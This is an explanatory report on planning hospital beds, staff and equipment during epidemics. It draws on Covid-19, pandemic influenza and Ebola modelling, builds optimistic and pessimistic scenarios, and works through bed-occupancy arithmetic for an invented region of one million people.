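# Planning hospital capacity in an epidemic with optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

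## What hospital planners need from a scenario

Hospital capacity planning in an epidemic means deciding how many beds, staff and machines to have ready for patients who have not yet fallen ill. Planners cannot wait to count those patients, because much of this capacity takes weeks or months to obtain. Instead, they describe several scenarios, some with few patients and some with many, and work out what hospitals would need in each. They then commit beds and money based on one scenario until better data come in. Most recent experience with this method comes from Covid-19, and most of the older tools come from pandemic influenza.

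Lead time, the time between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it, varies widely between resources. Space can be added quickly. Toner and Waldhorn (2020), in *What US Hospitals Should Do Now to Prepare for a COVID-19 Pandemic*, estimated that a hospital can free 10 to 20 per cent of its beds within a few hours, "if staffing is available", by speeding up discharges, doubling up single rooms and opening closed areas. It can add another 10 per cent within a few days by putting beds in lobbies, waiting areas and classrooms.

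Planners count staffed beds, meaning beds with the people and equipment needed to treat a patient in them, because staff are harder to add than beds. In *Intensive care*, Summers and Suntharalingam (2024) told the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 that hospitals can add bed spaces rapidly, but specialist staff take years to train. During an epidemic, hospitals mostly borrow staff from other departments and train them briefly, which leaves those departments short. They may also spread specialists across more patients. A patient on invasive mechanical ventilation, where a machine breathes for the patient through a tube, normally needs one specialist critical care nurse. In spring 2020 the National Health Service (NHS) allowed hospitals to stretch that to one specialist nurse for six such patients.

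Planners may have to order equipment before they know how much they will need. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020) describes the British effort to buy and build ventilators, which began on 3 March 2020. By the week of the mid-April peak, the government had about 600 newly bought or built machines, plus some 1,200 on loan from private hospitals and other owners. It reached its target of 30,000 only in early August. Meanwhile, the estimated need went from up to 59,000 on 12 February to 90,000 by early March, 17,500 on 24 March and 6,200 by 8 April, according to a parliamentary committee's findings reported in Wired-Gov's *Government “lost a crucial month” in “underprepared, slow” ventilators response*. Around the peak, patients occupied 3,880 of England's 6,818 working ventilator beds. The April estimate came too late to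 guide orders for that month, and a buyer who had waited for the estimates to settle would have received no new machines until well after the peak.

### Forecasts, scenarios and projections

Planners therefore need forecasts, scenarios or projections that reach at least as far ahead as their lead times. A forecast is what its makers expect to happen, taking all known uncertainties into account. A scenario is a future defined by stated assumptions about, for example, transmission, severity or policy. A projection is the set of numbers a model gives under a scenario's assumptions. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, contrast forecasts of "what will happen" with scenario projections of "what would happen if", but concede that there is no clear boundary between the two.

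This report uses an invented region of one million people as its example. The region's hospitals admit 20 epidemic patients a day, and the number doubles every week. A forecast states what is expected to happen, such as between 30 and 50 admissions a day next week. A scenario is an assumption, such as that people go on mixing as they do now for three more weeks. Under that scenario, the projection is 160 admissions a day at the end of the three weeks. Someone who thinks the government will probably close schools tomorrow can accept this projection as correct without expecting 160 admissions a day.

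Forecasters usually stop at a few weeks, partly because today's admissions predict tomorrow's well but next month's poorly. Over longer periods, people also change their behaviour, governments change the rules and new variants appear. A forecast that reflects this uncertainty eventually has too wide a range to help anyone decide. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined the forecasts of many teams, covered one to four weeks. Its sister project, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, published scenario projections for 12 to 52 weeks.

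The scenario teams gained those extra months by assuming values for the drivers that a forecaster would have to predict, which works only while the assumptions hold. In 7 of the 14 rounds that the Scenario Modeling Hub published, a change in the dominant variant contradicted the teams' assumptions. Howerton and colleagues report that unanticipated variants emerged a mean of 22 weeks and a median of 16 weeks into the projection period. The teams also took five weeks on average to release projections after defining a scenario, so planners had less time to use them before the assumptions failed. Even so, projections that hold for four or five months give planners enough time for many equipment orders that a four-week forecast would not.

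### The epidemic terms behind the numbers

The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An epidemic grows when it is above one and shrinks when it is below one, so small differences in it can change a hospital's plan. Adhikari, Fischer and colleagues (2020) gave a range of 2.0 to 2.6 for Covid-19 without countermeasures in *COVID19Surge*, the manual for a planning spreadsheet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They assumed that stringent shelter-in-place measures would halve new infections per case. Under those measures, a reproduction number of 2.0 would fall to 1.0 and the epidemic would level off, but 2.6 would fall only to 1.3 and the epidemic would keep growing.

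Hospital planners need to know how fast infections are growing, which the growth rate measures and the reproduction number alone does not. If each person infects two others, infections double every five days when transmission takes five days, but only every ten days when it takes ten. With a steady growth rate *r* per day, a count of *N* today becomes *N* × e^(*rt*) after *t* days, and the doubling time is ln 2 / *r*, or roughly 0.69 / *r*. In the invented region, the growth rate is 10 per cent a day, which gives a doubling time of about seven days.

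Patients reach hospital some time after infection. Covid-19 patients arrived five to seven days after their first symptoms, according to *Forecasting hospital-level COVID-19 admissions using real-time mobility data* (Klein, Zenteno and colleagues, 2023). The full delay also includes the days between infection and first symptoms. Suppose it is two weeks for every patient in the invented region. Admissions then reflect infections from two weeks earlier, so a planner who watches only admissions will miss more recent growth. Even if all transmission stopped today, admissions would still double twice, from 20 a day to 80, because those patients are already infected.

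Planners also need to know which patients the count includes. Klein and colleagues counted 9,263 Covid-19 hospitalisations in ten New England hospitals, of which 2,608 (28 per cent) were for some other reason, in patients who happened to be infected. These patients also needed isolation, but one with a broken leg, for example, needs an orthopaedic team rather than a respiratory one.

Hospitals treat most epidemic patients on general wards and the sickest in intensive care, which has more staff per patient and machines that support failing organs. England had only 3,654 intensive care beds on 30 January 2020, and 83.3 per cent were occupied, which left about 600 free for a population of some 56 million. Not all intensive care beds had the staff and equipment for invasive ventilation, and Summers and Suntharalingam suspect that some senior decision-makers missed this.

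Another confusion, between admissions and occupancy, is easier to fall into. Admissions are the patients arriving per day; occupancy is the number of beds in use at a given time. Occupancy depends on how long patients stay as well as on how many arrive, and it peaks later. Zhang, Meltzer and Wortley (2005), in *FluSurge2.0*, worked through an eight-week influenza pandemic in Atlanta. These are their figures for the most likely case:

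| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions in the week | 835 | 2,644 | 2,644 | 835 |
| Most patients in intensive care on one day | 125 | 539 | 583 | 311 |

Weeks 1 and 8 have the same admissions, yet intensive care holds two and a half times as many patients in week 8 because earlier arrivals are still there. The gap is wider when patients stay longer. The Atlanta example uses a stay of ten days in intensive care, while Adhikari and colleagues used 16 days for Covid-19 patients on a ventilator.

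Occupancy as a percentage also depends on which number of beds planners divide by. During Covid-19, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland divided the number of intensive care patients by the number of beds they had before the pandemic, while England divided it by the theoretical maximum after expansion. The invented region has 50 staffed intensive care beds, about the UK's pre-pandemic provision for a million people, and sets up 50 more bed spaces without hiring any nurses. With 60 patients, it is 120 per cent full by the first method and 60 per cent full by the second. Summers and Suntharalingam argue that the English method left the public, politicians and the media with little idea of how stretched the system had become.

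### Who plans what

National governments plan furthest ahead. They buy scarce equipment in bulk, pay for training and set staffing rules. In March 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* recommended that the UK's four governments work with the bodies that run hospitals on plans to scale up capacity rapidly. The plans should cover equipment, supplies, space and staff, including redeployment and training, and the governments should review them every three years. Each hospital body would keep an up-to-date record of the technical limits of its sites, such as power and oxygen supply.

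Regional planners have to keep a whole hospital system running for months and spread the load within it, sometimes with no agreed view of the future. In Alberta Health Services' *COVID-19 Models, Scenarios and Thresholds* (2020), a scientific committee advising the Canadian province's health system found too little evidence to name the most likely course of the epidemic. It still agreed that the province should plan for another 18 to 24 months of Covid-19 demand, and it recommended planning for several scenarios. Over shorter periods, regions matter because hospitals can help one another. Toner and Waldhorn set a very ambitious target, which was for the hospitals of each US region to be able to offer Covid-19 patients twice the region's licensed number of beds at two weeks' notice. But at the first British peak, staffing and safety made long transfers of critically ill patients rarely practical,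 so spare beds in one city did little to help a full hospital in another.

A single hospital makes its decisions over days and weeks. It can open extra intensive care space in as little as three days, though with more notice it can choose the rooms properly, draw up rotas and move out the patients who normally use them. Klein and colleagues argue that long-range scenarios for a city or state are of limited use for these decisions because their ranges are very wide and hospitals in the same city fill up at different times. Their model forecast admissions at five individual Massachusetts hospitals up to 21 days ahead. Hospital managers cannot use the longer scenarios to plan next week's rota, but they still need them for some decisions, such as how much planned surgery to schedule next season.

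### Planning before 2020: FluSurge

American planners had a common tool for this work well before Covid-19. The CDC produced FluSurge, a free spreadsheet, in 2004 and a second version in 2005. Users entered the local population in three age groups and the number of local beds, intensive care beds and ventilators. They then chose how long the pandemic would last (6, 8 or 12 weeks) and what share of people would fall ill (15, 25 or 35 per cent). FluSurge gave minimum, most likely and maximum estimates of weekly demand. Zhang and colleagues warned that these were estimates of what could happen rather than predictions, which makes them projections in the sense used here.

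US planning used two scenarios, a moderate pandemic like that of 1968 and a severe one like that of 1918. Federal planners assumed that 38 million people would need medical care in either scenario. In the moderate one, 1 million of them would be in hospital and 200,000 in intensive care, compared with 9.6 million and 2.9 million in the severe one.

FluSurge calculated only a moderate pandemic by default. For a severe, 1918-type pandemic, Meltzer (2006) told users in *Using FluAid and FluSurge to estimate the potential impact* to multiply the death and hospitalisation rates in a companion program by 8.22 and type the results into FluSurge by hand. This step was easy to overlook because FluSurge already offered a "maximum". In the Atlanta example, that maximum was 18,843 admissions, about a third above the most likely figure of 13,918, whereas Meltzer's multiplier would have given more than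 110,000. Reyes-Santias, Barrachina-Martinez and Vivas-Consuelo (2021) still mistook the built-in maximum for the 1918-type case in *Predictions of FluSurge 2.0 methodology on hospital utilization during the Covid-19 outbreaks*.

When Reyes-Santias and colleagues applied FluSurge to Covid-19 in 25 countries, the projected peak fell in week 7 wherever projected demand for intensive care exceeded capacity. They suspected a bias in the model. The likely cause is that FluSurge spreads a fixed total of patients over a symmetrical curve whose length the user has chosen. It does not simulate transmission, so planners cannot use it to estimate the effect of closing schools. Its successor of April 2020, COVID19Surge, simulated person-to-person transmission and let users compare up to three levels of social distancing with none.

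Neither tool could tell a hospital when to act. American hospitals had spent years writing plans for a surge of patients, Klein and colleagues note, but had done very little work on how large a surge might be or how long it might last. Planners who want to close that gap have to connect the scenarios to particular decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Frame the decision: what to add, by what date, and with what lead time.
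2. Build optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, whose assumptions lead to low and high hospital demand within the plausible range.
3. Convert each scenario into beds, staff and equipment.
4. Label the scenarios so that decision-makers know how to read them.
5. Choose a baseline, the scenario or figure on which current commitments rest.
6. Revise the baseline as data arrive.
7. Check the scenarios against what happened.
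8. Use the errors in the next plan.

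## Building the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

Building scenarios starts with the decision they will inform, because it determines which futures are worth describing. In early March 2021, 32 per cent of the million residents of Bristol, North Somerset and South Gloucestershire, in south-west England, had received at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. The government planned to lift all restrictions by 21 June. Managers of the local health system wanted to know how many patients to expect if vaccination kept to schedule, and how many more if it fell behind. The main difference between an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario was therefore the pace of vaccination.

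*COVID-19 epidemic modelling for policy decision support in Victoria, Australia 2020–2021* describes how modellers changed their scenarios to suit the decision at hand. While the state had no cases in the community, they estimated how likely a new outbreak was to grow. For decisions about easing restrictions, they projected when the epidemic would peak and how high. Hospital planners need the height and date of the peak, because the chance that an outbreak will grow is of little help in estimating how many beds they will need.

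### Choosing what to vary and by how much

Planners then list what could drive demand, which usually includes transmission, severity (the share of infected people who need hospital), immunity from vaccines or past infection, people's behaviour and government policy. Giving each of these five drivers a low and a high value would produce 32 scenarios, far more than a planning meeting can use. Planners therefore vary only one or two drivers, which should be both uncertain and important. For example, the number of people over 75 in a region strongly affects demand, but planners know it from the census, so they don't need to vary it.

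Planners can often use simple arithmetic to find which driver matters most. *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach* draws on US planning scenarios in which 20 to 30 per cent of people fall ill and 1.25 to 12 per cent of those need hospital. In the invented region of one million people, the two lowest values give 2,500 hospital patients and the two highest give 36,000. Severity, the share of ill people who need hospital, varies by a factor of 9.6, while the share who fall ill varies by a factor of only 1.5. A planner who can vary only one of them should vary severity, and could fix the share who fall ill at 25 per cent without narrowing the range of outcomes much.

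The low and high values should come from evidence, preferably from a place where the epidemic is further along. In 2020, Scottish planners were told to assume that 80 per cent of people would catch Covid-19 and that 12 per cent of those would need hospital. *Collaborative critical care prediction and resource planning during COVID-19* (Irvine, 2021) describes a local team that instead used Italian data and assumed that at most 5 per cent would be infected. In a region of a million people, the national assumptions give 96,000 hospital patients, while the local one gives at most 50,000 infections. Local evidence can also raise an assumption. The team learned from front-line clinicians that hospitals were admitting many patients without severe disease, whom the national model had left out.

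Evidence also limits how bad the high value should be. In May 2020 the British government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) agreed a "reasonable worst case", meaning a bad but plausible future to prepare for. The *Reasonable worst case planning scenario* (2020) describes two further scenarios that differed only in how fast the epidemic would grow as people relaxed and resumed precautions. The advisers kept a reproduction number of 2 as a more pessimistic test but judged 2.4 implausible.

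If the driver is a policy, the low and high values can be the limits of what governments might do. *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States* used such limits for the autumn and winter of 2020. In one scenario, states kept lifting restrictions at their current pace until the end of February 2021. This was a useful upper limit even if nobody expected states to do it.

Planners then give every other assumption the same value in all the scenarios. Otherwise, they cannot tell which assumption caused a difference in the results. They should still list these values, because some are guesses.

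### The two-by-two design

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub standardised this procedure. Howerton and colleagues report that it used four scenarios in every round except the first, combining two values of one driver with two values of another. The organisers usually chose values they expected to lie on either side of the true one. For example, vaccine coverage might reach 70 or 80 per cent, and a new variant might spread a little or a lot more easily. A driver could also be a decision, such as whether to authorise vaccines for children. The organisers chose the subject of each round through continuing discussions with state and federal health officials. Early rounds dealt mainly with vaccine supply and restrictions, and later ones with vaccine uptake and new variants.

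Suppose that planners in the invented region must decide whether to train more nurses for intensive care. They cannot influence the next two weeks of admissions, which will rise from 20 to 80 a day because of infections that have already happened. They do not know whether infections will stop growing today or in a week, or whether 5 or 10 per cent of patients will need intensive care. Their four invented scenarios give these daily figures once admissions level off:

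| | 5% need intensive care | 10% need intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Infections stop growing today | 80 admissions, 4 to intensive care | 80 admissions, 8 to intensive care |
| Infections stop growing in a week | 160 admissions, 8 to intensive care | 160 admissions, 16 to intensive care |

The optimistic scenario is at the top left and the pessimistic one at the bottom right. In the other two, the same number of patients need intensive care, but for different reasons, and planners would detect them through different data. Planners can start measuring now what share of patients need intensive care, but an extra week of growth will not appear in admissions until the third week. A plan with only the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios would leave out this difference.

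All four scenarios can fail together if the designers leave out a driver that later changes. After two rounds on the Omicron variant, the Hub made new variants that evade immunity one of the two drivers in each of rounds 13 to 16. Howerton and colleagues judged that the scenarios from those rounds stayed plausible to the end of their projection periods.

### Running the models and discarding misfits

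Lemaitre, Grantz and colleagues (2021), in *A scenario modeling pipeline for COVID-19 emergency planning*, describe software that turns a scenario into a projection. It first places some infected people in each area, based on reported cases or air travel. It then simulates transmission by moving people between four groups: susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. The user specifies when each restriction starts and ends, how much it reduces transmission and how quickly people tire of it. Finally, the software estimates hospital admissions, intensive care and ventilator use from daily infections, using the probability of each outcome and the delay before it. Early in the pandemic there were few data on how many infected people would need hospital care or die, so Lemaitre and colleagues let users vary severity separately from transmission.

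A model should be able to reproduce the recent past before it is used to project the future. *Data-driven mechanistic framework with stratified immunity and effective transmissibility* (Porebski, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2024) explains how one of the Hub's teams checked this. The team adjusted transmissibility week by week until simulated cases matched reported ones. The team did this for 420 combinations of uncertain quantities, such as the length of the incubation period, and dropped the combinations that fitted poorly. To project a future in which nothing changed, they carried recent transmissibility forward with random variation of up to 15 per cent either way. For winter, they raised transmissibility gradually to 1.6 times its late-summer level by the end of December.

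This kind of check rules out few possibilities early in an epidemic, because many combinations of values can produce the same few weeks of growth and then diverge. *Ebola Cases and Health System Demand in Liberia* (Drake, Kaul and colleagues, 2015) tried 5,000 sets of values for the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and kept a set if the reported cases fell within the range of 500 simulated epidemics. With data up to 2 September, 1,045 sets passed, and the middle half of their projections for the end of the year ran from 44,560 to 396,706 cases. With data up to 1 December, only 46 sets were left.

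### Pooling several models

Models can produce different results even when they start from similar data. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2014) compared models of the Liberian epidemic and found that their results differed on whether it was slowing down. A planner with only one model would not have known about this difference. In each round, the Hub therefore asked four to nine teams to run the same scenarios and combined their results.

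Each team supplied probabilities for a range of outcomes rather than a single number, and the Hub averaged those probabilities. This method is the linear opinion pool. If *F*₁(*x*) is the first team's probability that admissions will be *x* or fewer, and there are *n* teams, the pooled probability is

*F*(*x*) = [*F*₁(*x*) + *F*₂(*x*) + … + *F*ₙ(*x*)] / *n*.

From its fourth round, the Hub mainly used a trimmed version, which leaves out the highest and lowest values before averaging. Suppose five teams in the invented region put the probability of more than 100 admissions a day at 5, 20, 30, 40 and 90 per cent. The ordinary pool gives 37 per cent. The trimmed pool drops the 5 and the 90 and gives 30 per cent, so one team's extreme estimate has less influence.

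The Hub could have averaged the teams' projected patient numbers instead. If one team expected about 80 admissions a day and another about 160, the average would be 120, which neither team expected. The linear opinion pool gives half the probability to values around 80 and half to values around 160, so planners can still see the disagreement. Howerton and colleagues preferred the pool because they regarded the models as different hypotheses about the epidemic rather than imperfect measurements of the same thing. The pooled projections proved more reliable than any single team's, but pooling cannot correct an assumption that all the teams share.

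### The US projections for 2024-2025

*Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to the year from 28 April 2024. Nine teams took part. The six scenarios combined two rates at which the virus might evolve to escape existing immunity with three official recommendations on vaccination. The rate of escape was either 20 or 50 per cent a year. At 20 per cent, a vaccine matched to an April 2024 strain would be 20 per cent less effective against symptomatic infection with the strains of April 2025. The vaccine could be recommended for nobody, for high-risk groups or for everyone aged six months and over.

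All the teams assumed that the new vaccine would arrive on 1 September, would at first reduce the risk of hospitalisation by 75 per cent, and would have the same uptake as the previous year's in the groups advised to take it. Each team made its own assumptions about other matters, including how long past infection protects people. The pooled results therefore reflect both chance and the teams' disagreement about immunity.

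In the best case, with slow immune escape and vaccination recommended for everyone, the pooled projection was 550,000 hospitalisations over the year, with a 95 per cent prediction interval of 296,000 to 832,000. In the worst case, with fast escape and no recommendation, it was 931,000, with an interval of about 500,000 to 1.3 million. Each interval should contain the outcome 95 times in 100 if its scenario's assumptions hold. The two intervals overlap widely, so a total of 700,000 would have been compatible with either scenario.

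In the projections, the speed of immune escape affected hospitalisations more than the vaccine recommendation did. With vaccination recommended for everyone, fast escape instead of slow raised projected hospitalisations by 264,000, to 814,000. Under fast escape, recommending the vaccine for everyone rather than nobody prevented an estimated 104,000 hospitalisations. The teams built these scenarios to inform the vaccine recommendation, and the second comparison is the useful one for that decision. Because officials can't control how the virus evolves, hospital planners would have to prepare mainly for that.

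Hospitals would also need to know when patients will arrive, and an assumption common to all six scenarios led to errors in timing. The teams assumed that immune escape would proceed at a steady pace or in frequent small steps, and they projected the main peak for December to mid-January. But a variant that was better at evading immunity spread in summer, and the summer wave was larger than the winter one. Scenarios that contrasted a new variant in summer with one in winter might have helped hospitals more than scenarios that contrasted slow and fast immune escape.

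### Agreeing scenarios with the people who use them

The health system for Bristol and its neighbours had a Scenario Review Working Group that brought together public health officials, academic epidemiologists and commissioners (the NHS managers who plan and pay for local care). The group met weekly during the pandemic to update a library of plausible scenarios as circumstances changed. Modellers ran the scenarios through a local model, and the results went to the Bronze, Silver and Gold commands, the three levels at which the region managed the emergency.

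With a library of scenarios, planners do not have to create one from scratch each time a manager asks a question. Weekly meetings also reduce the risk that a modeller spends a month on a policy that officials have already abandoned. The group's founders recommend this arrangement from their own experience, without a comparison to regions that did not use it.

At national level, modellers, SAGE and the Cabinet Office agreed on five scenarios in May 2020. These appear in *Planning and reasonable worst case scenarios* by SPI-M-O, the group of modellers that advised SAGE. Two of the scenarios use SPI-M-O's short-term forecasts up to a date in May and then hold the reproduction number at one, so that infections stay roughly level. This is a sensible way to join a forecast to a scenario, because the forecast covers the weeks for which current data are informative and the assumption covers the rest.

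Later in 2020 a Cabinet committee agreed on three scenarios, including an optimistic one in which infections kept falling and the main danger came from abroad. Ministers are more likely to act on scenarios they have agreed on. But they may be reluctant to approve one in which their own policy fails, so modellers should have the right to add scenarios without being asked.

### When beds change the epidemic

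In the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the number of beds affected how many people became infected, because a patient in a treatment centre was less likely to infect relatives at home or mourners at a funeral. Modellers of the epidemic in Liberia therefore made the number of infections depend partly on the number of beds, whereas hospital planners usually treat the number of patients as outside their control.

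Lofgren, Rivers and colleagues (2014), in *The Potential Impact of Increased Hospital Capacity to Contain and Control Ebola*, started from a US commitment to build treatment centres with 1,700 beds. They varied the number of beds, the speed of building and the quality of infection control. Under the "conservative" assumption, treatment centres prevented 80 per cent of the infections that patients would otherwise cause in hospital and at funerals. Under the "ideal" one, they prevented all of them. Each scenario with new beds also had three times as many beds in simpler community centres. These are the median projections of new cases in the 90 days after 1 October:

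| New treatment-centre beds | Conservative infection control | Ideal infection control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 151,245 | 151,245 |
| 1,700 in ten weeks | 105,699 | 67,134 |
| 1,700 in five weeks | 97,922 | 64,253 |
| 3,400 in ten weeks | 93,554 | 62,451 |
| 3,400 in five weeks | 87,897 | 60,560 |

With conservative infection control, building twice as many beds in half the time prevented about 18,000 more cases than the planned programme. Raising infection control from conservative to ideal, with the planned number of beds, prevented about 39,000. The epidemic kept growing even in the best result in the table. Projected cases fell to 10,263 only when Lofgren and colleagues also assumed that patients reached hospital 25 per cent sooner and that community transmission halved.

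Drake and colleagues reached a similar result with a different kind of model. In their first version (Drake, Kaul and colleagues, 2014), the median projection for the end of the year was 130,862 cases with the existing 601 beds and 51,202 with 1,700 more. Adding 6,800 beds instead of 1,700 left the median almost unchanged at 51,260, because about 40 per cent of infected people still stayed at home. With 6,800 added beds and 85 per cent of infected people seeking hospital care, the median fell to 14,829.

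Far fewer people fell ill than in most of these scenarios. Liberia reported 5,836 cases between 3 September and 1 December, which brought its total to about 7,700. Drake and colleagues assumed 2.5 actual cases for each reported one, which would put the true total at about 19,000. That is fairly close to their scenario in which 85 per cent of infected people sought hospital care, and far below the three in which that share stayed at about 60 per cent. A CDC model had projected about 23,000 reported cases by 31 October if nothing changed. The actual figure was 6,525 (Washington and Meltzer 2015, *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*).

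Washington and Meltzer estimated that treatment units, community centres and safer care and burial elsewhere prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October. They used the same CDC model, so their estimate is not an independent check. Even if it is right, the prevented cases account for only a little over half of the gap between 23,000 and 6,525.

The timing suggests that the planned beds did not cause the fall in new cases. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* (Nyenswah, Kateh and colleagues, 2016) found that new cases peaked in early October, while the first of the new American centres was due to open on 25 October. By late September, Liberia already had more treatment beds than new cases. Burial teams were at work, and people had stopped touching one another and were travelling less. Liberia and its partners eventually built 25 of 27 planned treatment units. Three never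 opened, and many of the others stood partly empty.

The pessimistic projections helped persuade officials to plan units across the whole country. This was defensible in August, when the units were full and patients they had turned away were dying in the streets. But in the scenarios, extra beds alone slowed the epidemic without stopping it, and far fewer people fell ill if more of the infected also sought hospital care. Planners could have built the first units at once and later ones only if patients were coming forward.

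### Common faults

Setting every driver to its worst value produces a scenario that is much less likely than any of its parts. If five independent drivers each have a one in ten chance of being as bad as their high value, the chance that all five are is one in 100,000. If each high value doubles demand compared with the low one, demand with all five high is 32 times demand with all five low. Real drivers are not independent. Some worsen together, as when a new variant both spreads faster and evades immunity, while others offset each other, since people tend to avoid contact when a disease is very deadly. A pessimistic scenario therefore needs a reason why its bad values would occur together. One that combines a very deadly disease with no effort to avoid it suggests that the planners chose the worst value for each driver without considering how the drivers affect each other.

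A range is too wide when no decision makes sense at both ends. A region that expected 2,500 influenza patients might add nothing, while one that expected 36,000 would need field hospitals. To narrow the range, the planner can shorten the period it covers, so that fewer things have time to change, or collect data on the driver that contributes most to its width. Sometimes the evidence supports the whole range. The planner should then leave it wide, rather than narrow it to make the chart more useful, and look for decisions that are easy to reverse.

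Planners sometimes leave out the optimistic scenario because it seems complacent, and notice the gap only when admissions run below every scenario they have. During the British lockdown of early 2021, hospital admissions followed the more optimistic of the scenarios that modellers had produced several weeks before, according to the *SAGE 79 Minutes*. A hospital with only the more pessimistic scenarios would have had no plan for when to restart cancelled operations. The British modelling group SPI-M-O (2020) had included optimistic scenarios early in the epidemic, alongside the reasonable worst case, in its consensus statement of 25 March 2020.

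Scenarios can also be out of date before anyone reads them. The US Hub's longest release delay was ten weeks, and it cancelled its tenth round because Omicron emerged first. British officials at the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) labelled their scenarios for the winter of 2021/22 interim, and the Covid-19 Inquiry later published them as DHSC (2023). The officials listed the information they expected by late September, including final advice on booster vaccines, data on waning immunity and the effect of reopening schools. A hospital can use such a list to decide when to ask for a new version. Every scenario should also give the date of its most recent data, which can be much earlier than the date on the cover.

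### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

A planner who receives four scenarios will want to know how likely each one is, but many modellers refuse to answer. In its paper on the three scenarios that the Cabinet committee agreed, SPI-M-O wrote that "no likelihood is attached to any of these scenarios at this stage" and that the scenarios did not cover the full range of possible outcomes.

Modellers have good reasons for refusing to attach probabilities to scenarios. Some scenarios depend on what the reader decides, and a modeller cannot sensibly give a minister the probability that the minister will close schools. Others depend on events with too little history to give a frequency, such as the arrival of a variant like Omicron. The method can also rule out probabilities. Drake and colleagues warned that their results had no probabilistic interpretation, because they had only tested which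 sets of values were compatible with the data. If 900 of the 1,045 compatible sets lead to a large epidemic, the probability of a large epidemic is not therefore 86 per cent, because the count depends on which values the modellers chose to try.

Probabilities within a scenario are less controversial. The prediction intervals of Loo and colleagues apply only if the scenario's assumptions hold. The projections in the UK Health Security Agency's *EMRG medium-term projections for COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths* (2022) describe what would happen if recent trends continued and are explicitly "not forecasts or predictions". The range around such a projection leaves out the chance that the trend changes, so a reader who treats it as the full uncertainty will be too confident.

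Planners can reasonably attach probabilities to the scenarios if the drivers are outside their control, they have enough evidence or expert judgement to estimate the odds, and the scenarios together cover everything that could plausibly happen. They usually have to redefine the scenarios to meet the last condition. In the invented region, for example, the share of patients who need intensive care will almost certainly not be exactly 5 or 10 per cent, so each scenario has to stand for a range of values around its figure.

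Suppose that experts in the invented region give a 40 per cent chance that infections grow for another week and a 30 per cent chance that the share needing intensive care is nearer 10 than 5 per cent. If the two are independent, the pessimistic scenario has a probability of 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent, and the optimistic one 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. The other two scenarios, each with about eight intensive care patients a day, have a combined probability of 46 per cent. To find the overall chance of a given demand, the planners multiply each scenario's probability by the chance of that demand within it and add the results. Assigning these probabilities makes the result a forecast, and the planners should be as ready to defend the 40 and 30 per cent as any other number in it.

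## Converting scenarios into beds, staff and equipment

Most scenarios produce a curve of infections or admissions. Planners have to work out from this curve how many beds patients will occupy at one time, and from that how many nurses, ventilators and gowns the hospital will need. Each step multiplies the previous figure by a ratio or adds a delay, so an early error carries through to every later figure.

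### From infections to occupied beds

Planners first multiply daily infections by the share of infected people who need hospital, then shift the result forward by the time between infection and admission. In the invented region, 800 infections a day lead to 20 admissions a day two weeks later if 2.5 per cent of infected people need hospital, or 40 if 5 per cent do. This share is hard to measure early in an epidemic, because many mild infections go uncounted. If a region already has patients in hospital, its planners can instead start from the admissions they count and take only the growth rate from the scenario.

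The number of occupied beds then depends on where patients stay and for how long. In Australia, Tobin, Walker and colleagues simulated each patient's route through hospital (*A modular approach to forecasting COVID-19 hospital bed occupancy*). Patients start on a ward. Some move to intensive care and can then return to a ward, so one patient may need a ward bed twice. The team estimated the chances of hospital and intensive care admission for each ten-year age group from the latest week's cases. They corrected these estimates for people who had fallen ill but not yet reached hospital, because otherwise the newest cases would always have looked milder than they were.

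*Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 bed occupancy in wards and Intensive Care Units* describes a model with a similar chain of arrivals, stays and transfers, which four Dutch hospitals used during the country's second wave. The model puts no limit on the number of beds, so it estimates how many patients need a bed, whether or not the hospital has one. Planners have to compare that number with their capacity.

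### The bed formula

When admissions have been steady for long enough that as many patients leave each day as arrive, the number of occupied beds is

beds = daily admissions × mean stay in days.

In a calmer period than in the earlier examples, the invented region has admitted 20 epidemic patients a day for several weeks. Their mean stay is 8 days, so they occupy 160 beds.

This steady-state rule overstates the beds needed while admissions are growing, because it assumes patients have been arriving at today's rate for weeks. If admissions have only just reached 80 a day, the rule gives 640 beds, but fewer are needed because many current patients arrived last week or the week before, when admissions were lower.

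A better formula follows from one assumption, which is that the same fraction of patients leaves every day. With a mean stay of *L* days, that fraction is 1/*L*, or one patient in eight in the region. If admissions start at *a* per day and grow at rate *r*, and patients occupy *B*₀ beds at the start, the number of occupied beds after *t* days is

*B*(*t*) = [*aL*/(1 + *rL*)] e^(*rt*) + [*B*₀ − *aL*/(1 + *rL*)] e^(−*t*/*L*).

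The first term is the steady-state figure for that day's admissions, divided by 1 + *rL* to allow for growth in admissions. The second corrects for the region's starting point, since the region would have started with fewer beds occupied if admissions had been growing all along. This correction shrinks as the first patients leave, and with a mean stay of 8 days, 7 per cent of it remains after 21 days.

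Suppose that over the next 21 days admissions stay flat in the optimistic scenario, double once in the middle one and double twice in the pessimistic one. The daily growth rates are then 0, ln 2/21 (about 0.033) and ln 4/21 (about 0.066). In the pessimistic scenario, *rL* is 0.528, so the first term is 160/1.528 × 4, or about 419 beds, and the second term adds 4 beds.

| | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
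|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions on day 21 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Beds on day 21 by the steady-state rule | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Beds occupied on day 7 | 160 | 173 | 189 |
| Beds occupied on day 14 | 160 | 207 | 273 |
| Beds occupied on day 21 | 160 | 256 | 423 |

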